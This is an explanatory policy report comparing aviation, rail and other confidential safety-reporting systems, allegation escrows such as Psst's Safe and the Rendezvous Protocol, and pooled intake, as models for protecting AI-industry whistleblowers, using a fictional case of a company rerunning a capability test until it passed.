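The FAA's 2021 circular states that nobody has breached the confidentiality of ASRS under NASA's management. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, likewise wrote that the system had never revealed a reporter's identity. Over so many reports, this is strong evidence that an outside body can keep names secret. NASA also keeps the names only briefly, which makes a leak less likely.

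Both statements concern what NASA has disclosed. If a chief pilot reads a published narrative, recognizes the flight and says nothing, NASA has breached no confidence and will probably never hear about it. Neither statement mentions a test of how often this happens, which would require giving airline managers published narratives and flight schedules and asking them who wrote each narrative.

The record also includes few cases in which employees were hiding their identity from their employer. Airlines forward about 107,100 of the 126,000 reports a year, or 85 percent, from their own reporting programs. The employer already has these reports when NASA receives them, so NASA's editing hides the pilot's identity only from the FAA, other airlines and the public.

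The remaining 18,900 or so reports come directly from the people who wrote them, many of whom may have no employer to fear. If February 2026 was a typical month, general aviation pilots, who include people flying their own aircraft, send about 17,000 reports a year. Some of those may arrive through company programs, so these figures don't show how many direct reports come from airline staff. But probably only a small share of all reports come from people in the situation an AI reporter would be in.

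### Reports that keep the name

NASA leaves the reporter's name on any ASRS report that describes an accident or a crime, such as drug running or a bomb threat. It passes accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, and crime reports to the FAA and the Department of Justice. The form has a warning not to use it for either.

The FAA promises not to use other reports, or anything derived from them, to punish anyone. It can still act if it learns of a violation in another way, but the reporter then gets limited immunity. The FAA may find that a violation took place, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their certificate if the following conditions hold.

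- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The stamped strip proves that the last of these requirements was met. Because of that requirement, a pilot who delayed reporting would lose the immunity, although delay can protect an AI reporter. People also report for reasons other than immunity. Connell told AOPA that about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with broken rules.

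An intake body for AI reports would have trouble copying these exceptions. Suppose the company in the fictional example had knowingly given a regulator a false account of its test results, and the law made this a crime. Under ASRS's rule, the report would go to prosecutors with the reporter's name on it, so people making the most serious allegations would get the least protection. This matters less in aviation because a crash usually comes to light without a confidential report, whereas such a report may be the only source of information about a secret decision on a test. If the law allows it, an AI intake body could pass on the allegation and withhold the name. Either way, it should tell reporters beforehand what it will do.

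### Railroads and their peer review teams

NASA runs a similar system, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), for the Federal Railroad Administration. It receives about 4,000 reports a year, none of them forwarded by employers. Railroads join individually through agreements with the regulator. If processing costs $3 million a year here too, as NASA's filing indicates, each report costs about $750. A reporting system for AI that received a few dozen reports a year would cost far more per report, unless its analysts also did other work.

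C3RS follows most of the same steps as ASRS, but it also sends a de-identified summary to a peer review team for the reporter's own railroad, and the team may recommend changes. The people who receive the summary therefore know the trains, the routes and perhaps the reporter.

NASA's *Confidentiality* shows how an analyst would edit a report. In the original, Train 123 leaves one named station for another and enters a section at 32 miles per hour, where the temporary limit is 30. The analyst changes the names to Train A, Station X and Station Y, replaces the speeds with letters, and adds in brackets that the train was 2 miles per hour over the limit. This works well because the excess is what matters for safety, and the original speeds could help somebody identify the train.

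The edited version still contains the sentence "I applied the brakes". Its author was evidently driving, so a railroad that works out which train it was needs only the crew list. The same method applied to the most specific version of the fictional AI report would give something like this:

> At a meeting, Manager A told us to keep rerunning Test B until it passed. The first run scored X [about a fifth above our limit]. We changed two settings, and the fifth run scored Y [just below the limit].

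Every name is gone, and a stranger would learn nothing about where this happened. Management would recognize the meeting at once and would still have six suspects. (An analyst who knew how AI companies test their models might well catch the "us".)

C3RS can accept this risk because it also relies on promises. NASA tells reporters that, under the agreements with the railroads, the regulator may not use their reports for enforcement. According to its filing, reporters are also entitled to protection against action by their employers. A railroad that recognizes the driver has therefore agreed in advance not to punish them for what the report says, a protection that editing the report could not provide.

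### Asking the employer for an answer

Some systems send each edited report to the company it concerns and ask for a reply. CIRAS, a hotline for transport workers, does this in Britain and Ireland. CHIRP, which NASA dates to 1982, takes up concerns in British aviation and shipping. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) runs REPCON, which covers aviation, shipping and rail.

These systems have to keep in touch with the reporter for longer than ASRS does. At CIRAS, only a three-person team knows who the reporter is. CIRAS's *Why we take confidential reports—not anonymous—and what the difference is* explains that the team needs to be able to ask follow-up questions. The team also shares the company's reply with the reporter, who can then put further questions to the company without being named. The reporter may immediately recognize an evasive reply that an outsider might accept.

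CIRAS also accepts concerns about companies the reporter doesn't work for. This gives some protection, because a company that receives a report can't assume that one of its own staff made it. If CIRAS can't guarantee confidentiality, as might well happen with a report from a team of six, it doesn't take the concern forward and tells the reporter where else to go. It does the same with issues that need immediate attention.

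According to ATSB's *REPCON*, REPCON staff remove personal details from a report and send the text to the reporter, who must authorize it before anything else happens. ATSB says the text can go back and forth several times, because the reporter has to feel safe and the company has to be able to find the problem. The company then has five working days to reply, unless it gets an extension. REPCON forwards the text and the reply to the regulator, which must also respond.

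ASRS's published procedure has no such step. Its analysts may call the reporter to clarify a point, but they choose the wording themselves. That may be reasonable for a database in which most reports resemble hundreds of others. But the reporter's approval seems essential when a report goes to the employer, because the reporter knows which phrases colleagues would recognize.

Even with the reporter's help, the de-identified text can be too vague for one reader and too revealing for another. ATSB's *REPCON confidential reporting means safer flying* describes a case in which the aviation regulator encouraged the reporter to call the regulator's own confidential line with more specific details. In another case, someone complained in 2016 that a ground operations controller worked 11-hour shifts with no scheduled breaks and might get fuel or freight figures wrong. Only one person did this job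 on each shift, so the company could easily have suspected the controllers, though a colleague could also have written the report. Leaving out the job would have made the complaint useless. The report named it, and the company carried out a detailed fatigue analysis and reviewed the controllers' schedules.

### When is a report edited enough?

ASRS analysts judge whether a report still identifies anyone. A US federal rule on patient safety, 42 CFR 3.212, instead sets out two formal ways to show that a document no longer identifies a provider or a reporter. The rule applies to information that hospitals and other health care providers share with patient safety organizations, which study errors and near misses.

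One method is statistical and requires a person with suitable expertise to conclude that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the provider or reporter from the document, either alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also record the methods and results.

The other method is a checklist. The editor removes names, contact details, license numbers and other identifiers, including those of employers and relatives. The editor also removes places smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of some postcodes, every part of a date except the year, and any other unique characteristic. Whoever releases the document must not actually know that the remaining information could identify the person.

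The statistical method suits AI reports better because it takes into account who will read the document. An expert who considered a developer's calendars and access logs could not honestly call the risk of identification "very small" for a report that only six people could have written, and might hesitate to call it that for one that 40 could have written.

The checklist is cheaper and more predictable, but it can discourage an intake body from asking questions. If the body asks how many people attended a meeting and learns that there were six, that knowledge may prevent it from releasing the report, even though it could have released the same text in good faith had it never asked. An AI intake body that adopts a checklist should therefore require its staff to ask. It should also be cautious about keeping only the year in dates, since a regulator that learns of a planned release "in 2026"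 can't tell whether it has a week or ten months to act.

### What de-identification costs

Once ASRS has returned the identification strip and destroyed the original report, nobody can ask the reporter for missing details, such as the weather or which software version was running. Each record has a number, but NASA cannot trace it to a person. In aviation, another pilot will often report something similar, but if a report about a repeated AI test leaves out which settings the company changed, there may never be another report on that test.

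NASA does not check whether reports are true, and it tells users so in *ASRS Database Online*. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Because de-identification removes the date, flight number and airline, outside readers can't look up that data to correct honest mistakes.

ASRS data also can't show how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary and some groups are more likely than others to know about the system or have reasons to use it. If reports of confusing charts double in a year, the charts may have become worse, or a union may have reminded its members to report. The FAA therefore advises against using the data for distributions or trends. NASA's *ASRS* acknowledges that people sometimes treat voluntary reports as a representative sample. This problem would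 exist even if reports were named, but anonymity makes it harder to detect when one person has filed several.

Connell said in 2018 that the public online database contained about 7 percent of the reports received, chosen by the analysts. ASRS keeps a broad category for every report, including those it doesn't publish. Editing by hand is probably one reason for the low share. Connell also said that the budget had been flat since 1997, although the number of reports kept breaking records. When the FAA wanted to study general aviation, ASRS de-identified every report from that group, which made more than 40,000 available.

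A published selection of reports is fine for learning about hazards, since analysts pick the most instructive cases. It is less suitable for judging whether an industry is becoming safer. An AI intake body that publishes only selected reports should at least say how many it received and how it chose the ones it published.

### The pilot survey that NASA redacted

NASA used the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) to try to measure how often safety events occur, which ASRS cannot do. Between 2001 and 2004, interviewers questioned a sample of about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 other pilots by telephone, asking how often they had experienced bird strikes, engine failures and similar events. NASA promised the pilots confidentiality.

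NASA then ended the project without publishing the results. When the Associated Press requested the data, NASA refused, partly because releasing them might damage public confidence in airlines and their commercial welfare. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* (2005), a critical account by an advocacy group, updated in 2008, describes the outcry and congressional hearing that followed. NASA's administrator called the wording regrettable, said the main concern was that the data could identify pilots, and agreed to release the data after redaction. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Air Safety Details Held Up* (2007), NASA estimated that checking all the interviews might take up to a year. It released a first version on 31 December 2007 and a fuller one in September 2008.

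The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed both versions. Its report, *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), found that the redaction had a "severe negative impact" on analysis. The table shows some of the changes.

| Change to the data | Release | Effect on analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the year of each interview remained | Both | No seasonal patterns, and no clear view of what a new procedure changed |
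| Hours flown grouped into bands | Both | Less certain event rates for particular groups, such as inexperienced pilots |
| Number of flights missing from the main data | 2007 | No rates for events that depend on the number of takeoffs and landings |
| Unusually high counts replaced with the next closest value | 2007 | Event rates too low, and no way to tell real clusters from typing errors |
| A separate file for each type of event, with pilots in a different random order | 2008 | No way to see whether one pilot gave implausible answers throughout |

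The year was an especially poor choice because interviewers had asked about the previous 30 to 90 days. If they asked about the previous 60 days, about a sixth of the events reported for one year could have happened in the year before.

Some of the changes did little harm. NASA gave only the size of the aircraft each pilot flew most, but about three quarters of the pilots had flown only one type. Other changes were unnecessary. For example, NASA could have published total flying hours for domestic and international flights without endangering confidentiality. The Council concluded that those who redacted the data had not fully considered how people would use them.

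The redaction also made it harder to correct for double counting, such as when a captain and a first officer both mention the same bird strike. Jon Krosnick, who helped design the survey, told the Union of Concerned Scientists that the original data allowed this correction but the released data did not, because it lacked the exact dates, the aircraft models and the size of each airline's fleet. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US government's audit office, found that choices NASA made to protect pilots' privacy when it designed the survey had complicated this kind of correction even in the original data.

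Besides the problems with NASA's redaction, National Research Council reviewers found badly worded questions, a sample with too many pilots of wide-body aircraft, and many implausibly large answers. They advised against using the public data to estimate rates or trends. They never saw the original data, so they couldn't say how much a better redaction would have helped.

The GAO said NASA should have worked out how to release the data while protecting confidentiality before the first interview. During the planning stage, an advisory group was assured at a briefing that freedom of information requests would pose no risk to confidentiality. Apparently nobody planned for releasing the data, and NASA had to improvise under pressure from Congress. The GAO pointed out that other agencies had found ways to give sensitive data to suitable researchers, so NASA had options besides redacting everything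 for everyone or releasing nothing.

An AI intake body would plan by deciding early which questions its data should answer. If it wants to know whether companies repeat safety tests more often shortly before a launch, it can replace each test's date with the number of weeks until the launch. In a published collection that names no companies, the number of weeks reveals much less than the date and preserves what the analysis needs.

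### How far the aviation comparison holds

In a workforce of thousands, the FAA can't tell which pilot made a report, but the airline can because it knows who was flying. As the share of forwarded reports shows, aviation mostly doesn't try to hide pilots from their employers. Many airlines have agreements with the FAA and the pilots' union under which pilots report to the company and receive limited immunity from the FAA. Like an airline, an AI company knows which six people were at a meeting, but it may not have made such an agreement.

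The immunity would not help the reporter in the fictional example much either. It covers the regulator's penalties for a pilot's own unintentional mistake, but this reporter made no such mistake and is afraid of being fired. The head of testing, who gave the instruction, would not qualify under a similar rule because the act was deliberate.

*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) states that ASRS is neither a whistleblowing system nor a system for accountability or enforcement. It is meant to find out why something went wrong, not who was involved. CIRAS tells companies that it is not a whistleblower, an investigator or a channel for grievances. REPCON staff must be satisfied that a reporter wants to promote safety and isn't trying to damage a rival or pursue an industrial agenda. An employee who has been arguing with management about a test for months might find that hard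 to prove.

These limits make the systems easier for companies to accept. An airport can repaint a taxiway without admitting that anyone behaved badly, but a company accused of repeating a test until its model passed has more to lose and more reason to look for the reporter. NASA warns that companies running their own reporting systems may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad.

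Many AI safety reports would nevertheless fit the aviation model well. An engineer might accidentally leave a monitoring tool switched off, or two teams might each assume that the other had checked a model before release. Staff could report such near misses without accusing anyone, and other companies could learn from them. A reporting system for AI near misses could copy ASRS closely, including the outside recipient, the quick alerts and the return of the reporter's name. Companies would also need to agree not to punish people who report. Accusations against management need a separate route that works without the company's goodwill, and reporters should be able to tell which route they are using before they write anything.

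Finding people to edit the reports could also be harder. ASRS can hire retired pilots and controllers from across the country, most of whom will never have met the reporter. Somebody who knows enough about dangerous-capability tests to edit the fictional report well has probably worked at one of a few companies, and may be able to guess which six people were in the room.

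## Holding a report until others match it

Analysts in aviation's confidential systems read each report when it arrives. An information escrow instead keeps a report sealed until a stated condition is met, usually that other people have made matching reports. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) worked out the idea in *Information Escrows*, mainly for sexual harassment at universities. A student deposits a complaint about a professor with a neutral third party, which forwards it to the university only if someone else deposits a complaint about the same professor. The professor isn't told about the complaint before then either.

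### Why nobody wants to go first

Somebody who complains alone is easy to discredit and punish. People who complain later run less risk, so everyone has a reason to wait, and the first complaint may never come. Economists call this the penguin problem, after hungry penguins at the edge of the ice who each wait for another to dive first because there may be a killer whale in the water.

People may also wait because they aren't sure what they saw was wrong, and would feel surer if others objected too. In the fictional example of the repeated safety test, someone at the meeting could easily wonder whether the company was gaming the test or just fixing a faulty setup, and might report it if they knew a colleague was worried.

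People who use an escrow don't know whether their complaint is the first or the second, which protects whoever files first. It also makes the second complaint more credible, because its author can't have copied a complaint that nobody had seen.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where some professors each harass one to four students, and 10 percent of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. When an escrow is available, 5 percent of the victims who would have complained directly use it instead, as do 15 percent of those who would have stayed silent. The escrow raises the chance that a harassing professor is investigated from 27.3 to 31.2 percent, although about three quarters of the deposited reports are never matched. If three matching reports are needed for release instead of two, 97.1 percent are never matched, and investigations become slightly rarer than with no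 escrow.

Ayres and Unkovic based these inputs on informal guesses by professors and students, so the simulation can't predict how a real escrow would perform, but it does show how one can make investigations less likely. This happened to a slight degree in a variant where 70 percent of victims would complain directly. It also happened with the original 10 percent, once somewhat more than a quarter of those direct complainants switched to the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic conclude that an escrow is most likely to help where few people report and more than one person knows about the wrongdoing.

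### Callisto's results

In 2012 nobody had built such an escrow for allegations. Project Callisto later built one for sexual assault at universities. A survivor enters their own name and something that identifies the attacker, such as a phone number or social media handle, and Callisto encrypts both (Bellos, 2022, *Can a new form of cryptography solve the internet's privacy problem?*).

Thirteen universities with more than 100,000 students had adopted Callisto by the time Arun, Kate and colleagues published *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2020). They cite figures showing that survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report the assault as those who didn't, and that the average time before a student reported fell from 11 months to 4. The first figure probably overstates the effect, since people who look up a reporting site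 may already be thinking about reporting. Neither figure shows how often two survivors' reports matched.

Reports would also be harder to match in an escrow for safety reports than in Callisto. Two students who have never met will enter the same digits for the same attacker's phone number, but two engineers may describe the same safety problem quite differently.

### What Psst's Safe does now

Psst is a nonprofit founded in 2024 that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry and the US government. It opened its own escrow, the Safe, in January 2025. A depositor selects an employer and a subject from menus, writes a description, and chooses one of three options, which Psst describes as follows.

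1. The report stays sealed unless it matches another deposit, and the depositor can then speak to a lawyer.
2. The report goes to Psst's lawyers immediately.
3. The Safe stores the report privately with a date stamp, in case the depositor wants to use it later.

The third option is useful even if nobody else ever comes forward, because it preserves an account written while the events were fresh.

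People do the matching in the current version. The Safe encrypts the description but leaves the company's name and the area of work readable to the lawyers, according to Psst. When the lawyers find a match, they decrypt the reports of people who asked for advice if their report matched another, and contact each of them separately. Depositors don't learn who the others are, though they may later decide to act as a group.

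The lawyers hold the key to all deposits that they are allowed to read, so the deposits stay sealed only if the lawyers keep their word. Time points out that an adversary could sue to get the key. Legal privilege should protect the deposits in court, but only against opponents who respect the law.

Few people seem to have used the Safe as an escrow so far. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from a network of investigative journalists, reports about 100 requests for support in Psst's first year, 55 of them through the Safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson said the matching system had found at least one match and more people needed to know about it. These figures show demand for confidential legal advice but are too small to show whether matching works.

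In its funding proposal, *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action*, Psst scheduled a more automated version for early 2025, with better checks on who is depositing and a language model to find patterns. Jones (2025) reported in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that staff were still matching reports by hand in August 2025. In 2026, Psst's *About US* page advertised a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next version from prototypes, some developed at Harvard.

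### The Rendezvous Protocol, step by step

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built those prototypes with Psst in 2025. The lab's Rendezvous Protocol is meant to make it impossible for anyone, including Psst, to read a report until enough other reports match it. Trapp, an engineer there, describes how it works.

1. The reporter proves that they work at the company without giving a name, and receives a digital credential.
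2. The reporter tags the report with the company and a type of issue, such as fraud or AI safety.
3. The reporter's own device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient can read it. This may be Psst, another lawyer or a journalist.
4. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers that separate organizations run.
5. When enough reports with the same two tags have arrived, each server independently sends its fragments to the recipient. If enough servers do so, the recipient can put the reports together and decrypt them.

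The fourth and fifth steps use threshold cryptography, which splits a secret so that a set number of pieces can rebuild it but fewer pieces are useless. The protocol has two thresholds, one for the number of matching reports and one for the number of servers that must agree. A single server can't open a report early or block its release. Even if enough servers conspired, they would obtain only encrypted text, which they couldn't read without the recipient's key.

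The lab also considered trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting even the computer's owner see the data. Reporters could check remotely that the hardware was running the right matching program. They would still have to trust the manufacturer, and some designs have had security flaws, so Trapp suggests combining hardware from several manufacturers with the Rendezvous Protocol.

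### Proving employment without a name

The lab developed three ways to carry out the first step. One checks whether the reporter is connected to the company's network, while disguising the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. Another relies on sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, which verify work email addresses. A browser extension produces proof that the site has verified an address at the company, without revealing whose it is. This method also works for former employees who verified their address before leaving.

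In the third method, the software generates a random grocery list, which the reporter emails from their work address to their private one. Company mail servers usually digitally sign outgoing messages, so the received email proves that someone with a work account sent that particular list.

Each method has weaknesses. The first requires the reporter to use the company's network, which Psst tells depositors never to do. The third leaves an email in the company's records, and an employer that knew about the tool could search for odd grocery lists. The LinkedIn method looks safest for someone who verified their work address long ago, because it requires no new contact with the employer's systems.

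All three prove only that someone belongs to the company. In the fictional example, any of the 3,000 staff could obtain a credential, although only 40 can see the test results. A credential for a smaller group would make reports more believable, but it would also reduce the anonymity set to that group even before anyone read the report.

### Letting each reporter choose the number

Arun and colleagues proposed a similar system, called Secure Allegation Escrows, in 2020. It also divides each report among several independent organizations, and a majority of them must cooperate to open it. But each reporter chooses how many matching reports, including their own, must be able to open together. Suppose three people report the same matter and choose thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. The report with a threshold of 5 can't open because there are only three reports. That leaves two, which is too few for the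 report with a threshold of 3, so the report with a threshold of 2 has no other report to open with. If a fourth person then reports with a threshold of 3, the system opens every report except the one with a threshold of 5.

A match in this system also reveals the reporters' names to a designated authority. Reporters register with a passport or employee ID before they have anything to report, and the organizations can recover the name only if a majority of them cooperate. Arun and colleagues wanted to discourage false reports this way. They suggest that a company could have all staff register when they join, so that registering doesn't look suspicious. To hide when real reports arrive, the organizations also file meaningless ones at random times, much like the dummy messages in Chaum's email system. (Other cryptographers have since found attacks on the design that can compromise reporters'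 privacy.)

| | Psst's Safe, current version | Rendezvous Protocol | Secure Allegation Escrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could open a sealed report early | Psst's lawyers | Enough servers, together with the recipient | A majority of the organizations |
| Who sets the number of reports | Psst | The recipient | Each reporter |
| What a match reveals about the reporter | The contact details they gave, which can be anonymous | The employer | The real name |
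| Status | In use | Prototype | Prototype |

A safety reporter who fears being fired would find the last design acceptable only if the authority receiving the names were independent of the employer.

The threshold is also difficult to choose. Arun and colleagues argue that someone who accuses an employer may be little better off with one or two supporters than with none, and that a much higher threshold could be appropriate. Ayres and Unkovic prefer a threshold of two because higher ones leave so many reports unopened. Their reasoning is probably more relevant at an AI developer, where reports about a meeting of six people could never reach a threshold of seven.

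### Three matching reports from a team of six

Suppose three of the six people at the meeting deposit reports, and all three are opened when the third arrives. The most obvious benefit is corroboration, which adds more when there is less other evidence for the claim. The test logs already show the repeated runs, so extra reports add little there, but three accounts of the head of testing's instruction are much better than one.

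The accounts would still be less independent than those of Callisto's users. Two students who have never met strongly corroborate each other when they describe the same behavior, but people on one team have probably discussed what happened and may have settled on a shared version.

The second benefit is that the people who report share the risk. One of Psst's first cases concerned a group of former Microsoft employees who disclosed the company's dealings with oil companies. Gibson told Time that Microsoft couldn't immediately identify the source, so it couldn't go after one individual. Microsoft also couldn't fire the employees, since they had already left. If three current employees on a team of six report together, a company that fires them loses half the team, which may make it hesitate.

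However, a match also makes it easier for the company to find at least one of the reporters. If the company knows that exactly three of the six members reported, each member has a 50 percent probability of being a reporter, compared with 17 percent after a single report. The table gives these probabilities for different numbers of reports, and for the case in which one member is a known critic whose odds of having reported are five times anyone else's.

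| Matching reports | Each of 6 people, evenly suspected | A critic among the 6 | Each of 40 people, evenly suspected | A critic among the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 50% | 2.5% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 71% | 5% | 21% |
| 3 | 50% | 83% | 7.5% | 29% |

Identifying all three reporters becomes harder, since there are 20 possible groups of three among six people. But an employer that wants to make an example of somebody doesn't need all three names. If it picked one of the six at random, it would have an even chance of punishing a real reporter.

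The number of reports is therefore itself an identifying detail, and the intake body could share it with the regulator but not the company. The three reports also need to be edited together. If one mentions something that only two people knew, the company can narrow its author down to those two, however carefully the other reporters wrote theirs.

If three matching reports could have come from any of 40 people, each person has a 7.5 percent chance of being one of the reporters, which is lower than the 17 percent chance when there is one reporter in a group of six. Waiting for a match therefore protects people best when the report has already been generalized to fit a fairly large group. In a group of six, a match strengthens the evidence and spreads retaliation across more people, but it does little to hide who reported.

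### Reports that never match

A small team also makes a match less likely. Suppose one person at the meeting has deposited a report, and each of the other five has a 15 percent chance of doing the same, the share that Ayres and Unkovic assumed for silent victims. The chance that at least one of them does is 56 percent. If release requires three reports, the chance of release falls to 16 percent. The 40 people who can see the results include more potential reporters, but those who only saw a file may feel less responsible for reporting it. If each of the other 39 had a 2 percent chance of depositing a report, the chances of release would be about the same, at 55 percent for two reports and 18 percent for three.

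An escrow helps least when only one person knows about a problem. If a single engineer notices that a safeguard against weapons-related requests has stopped working, no colleague can file a matching report, so the engineer's report stays sealed however grave the danger. Such a report is also the easiest to trace to its author from its content.

The designers mainly address this problem by letting the reporter stop waiting. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors turn a sealed complaint into a direct one at any time, and would remind them before a legal deadline expires. Psst aims to arrange a meeting within five days for anyone who asks for immediate advice, and gives a contact on the messaging app Signal for more urgent cases. AIWI's *Psst.org*, an entry in a directory of support for AI whistleblowers, also says that Psst can fast-track urgent cases.

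These options work if the reporter recognizes the urgency. An intake body that reads reports on arrival may notice that a company plans to release the model next week, but nobody can notice this while a report is sealed. It would help if the escrow asked each depositor for a date after which it should open the report without a match, or at least contact them. In the fictional example, that date would have to leave the regulator enough time to act before the release.

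Publishing the number of deposits could encourage more people to use the escrow, which would produce more matches. But if the total for one small department rises by one just after an incident, the person responsible may guess who complained. Ayres and Unkovic therefore favor publishing totals only for large employers and on a regular schedule, which works much like releasing reports in batches.

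### Choosing what counts as a match

The Rendezvous Protocol matches reports only by company and type of issue. At an AI developer, the "AI safety" tag could cover the repeated test, poor security for a model's weights and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. If three people each reported a different one of these problems, the protocol would release their reports together even though none supported the others.

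Such coincidences can be common. Suppose 55 deposits are spread at random over 20 companies and five types of issue, which makes 100 combinations. On average, about 15 pairs of deposits will share both tags by chance. With 50 types of issue, the average would fall to about 1.5 pairs, but people with the same concern might then choose different tags. One witness to the repeated test might select "evaluations", another "misleading statements" and a third "pressure from management". If each picks one of these three tags at random, any two witnesses will agree a third of the time, and all three only a ninth of the time.

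A poor match does the most harm to whoever made the more serious claim. Ayres and Unkovic give the example of a student who says a professor demanded sex under threat of a bad grade, and who is matched with a student complaining about the same professor's inappropriate jokes in lectures. The first student ends up almost as alone as if she had complained directly, which she had chosen not to do. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let the third party read the complaints and decline to forward a poor match, though they accept that it will sometimes misjudge a match.

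In Psst's Safe, lawyers can make this judgment once they have decrypted two reports. This is probably the best arrangement for now, because a bad match then leads to a confidential conversation with the reporter rather than a disclosure to the employer. Gibson has also sketched a version in which a language model on a closed system would compare the texts, and a person would read them only after a match. The model would have to match statements such as "we removed the scratchpad" and "they made the test easier", which may describe the same event, and it could make mistakes that nobody would see while the reports remained sealed.

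### False deposits

A manager who suspects that somebody has reported the repeated test could deposit a matching report to find out. With a threshold of two, one false deposit is enough to open the genuine report. Proof of employment doesn't prevent this, since the manager works there too. Trapp writes that lawyers or journalists would filter out spurious reports later, but by then the genuine report is open, and nobody else has made a genuine one. The designers would also have to ensure that one employee with two credentials can't count as two people.

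Arun and colleagues discourage such probes by attaching a real name to every report. A manager might still try to avoid discovery by choosing a threshold so high that the false report never opens but can be compared with others. Their system therefore lets a minority of the organizations compare two reports only if both are waiting for the same number of further matches. The manager can then use a false report to detect a genuine one only if both are at the same risk of being opened. This deters people who fear legal action or public embarrassment, but perhaps not a manager acting with the company's approval.

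Ayres and Unkovic would also prevent depositors from withdrawing a complaint for the first year or two, so that nobody could deposit one briefly only to see whether it matched. This rule may deter some honest reporters, who might want to change their minds if their situation at work gets worse. Psst lets people withdraw at any point.

Psst contacts depositors separately, which limits what a false depositor can learn. The manager would find out that a match exists, but not who made the other report. If the tag was broad, the other report might not concern the test, but if it was narrow, the manager would know that somebody had reported the test, probably one of the six people at the meeting. Psst's lawyers could make their calls less revealing by also contacting some depositors who have no match, if those depositors had agreed to this in advance.

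## Pooling reports from several employers

Unlike an escrow, which combines reports about one employer, a pooled intake is a single body that receives reports about many. It can publish what it learns without naming any of them, much as ASRS does for airlines. If AI developers shared a pooled intake, a report about one developer might be harder to trace, because it could be about any of the others.

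### Who the pool hides the reporter from

Suppose that five developers each have 40 staff who can see the results of dangerous-capability tests, and that a pooled intake publishes this finding:

> A frontier AI developer changed the settings of a dangerous-capability test and repeated it until the model passed.

A member of the public who knows nothing else has 200 people to choose from, five times as many as if the finding had named the developer, which adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of uncertainty. Somebody at a rival that has never done this can rule out the rival's own 40 staff, which leaves 160. But the developer that repeated the test will recognize it and still have 40 suspects, so pooling adds no uncertainty for the employer.

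Details in the finding can shrink the group of 200 possible reporters. If it also mentions a release planned for the summer, and only two of the five developers have announced one, the public can narrow the group to 80.

Hiding a reporter from the public and from rivals still has some value. In a small industry, a rival may be the reporter's next employer. But the current employer has the most power to retaliate, and some employers search hard for the source. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read the company's Slack messages, email and documents. The team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it looked for staff who had access to the leaked information. AIWI relies on press reports that had one anonymous source, and it did not ask OpenAI to confirm them.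 Leaving the company's name out of an article would not stop such a search, because the search compares the text with the company's own files.

Pooling can protect a reporter from their employer if several developers have the same problem. Suppose one of five developers knows that it repeated a test until its model passed, and thinks there is a probability q that each of the other four did the same. If reports are rare and equally likely at every developer that did this, the probability that a single published report is about this developer is 1/(1 + 4q). The table shows the resulting probability for each of its 40 possible reporters, if it suspects them equally.

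| Chance that each other developer did the same | Chance that the finding is about this developer | Chance that a given one of the 40 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 71% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.5% |

Pooling protects reporters less as the number of developers in the finding grows. Suppose all five developers repeated tests and the intake body has one report from each of three. Publishing "three developers" raises the chance that any given developer is included to 60 percent, and the chance that any given possible reporter made a report to 1.5 percent. With reports from all five, the latter rises to 2.5 percent, the same as without pooling. Publishing "more than one developer" would be safer than giving an exact number and would still show that the problem isn't limited to one company.

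A reporter usually can't tell whether other developers have the same problem, but the intake body may be able to. It could hold a report until a similar one arrives about a different developer. This would be an escrow that matches reports by problem instead of by employer. Each employer would then be unsure whether its own staff had reported anything. Matching this way would also take longer, because someone at another company has to notice the same problem and decide to report it.

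### How airlines pool their data

Competitors in other industries already share safety information through a neutral third party. In October 2007, the FAA and the US aviation industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), according to ASIAS's *About*. Airlines contribute safety data, which ASIAS combines with data from the FAA, manufacturers and public sources.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, holds the airlines' data. According to NBAA (2017), the trade association for business aviation, ASIAS collects the data, removes information associated with the operator, and then aggregates the rest. Pooling lets analysts see patterns that no single airline could. If a confusing approach causes one bad descent a year at each of ten airlines, each airline may attribute its own to chance, but analysts can see all ten in the pooled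 data.

The airlines take part on the condition that ASIAS uses sensitive and proprietary information only to advance safety. According to ASIAS, a joint body called the United States Aerospace Safety Team is responsible for keeping the participants' trust and checking the quality of each analysis.

McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* gives ASIAS much of the credit for the safety record of US aviation. But McCollum was writing for MITRE, which has an interest in that conclusion, and much else about flying changed over the same years. The better evidence for the model is that other organizations have copied it. According to MITRE, the US health department based a partnership against health care fraud on ASIAS in 2012, in which government agencies and private insurers send data to a trusted third party. Evidently, competitors in other industries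 will share sensitive data too. In both partnerships, though, the organizations decide what to share, and the data are not accusations against them by their own employees.

### How offshore oil companies took over the reporting

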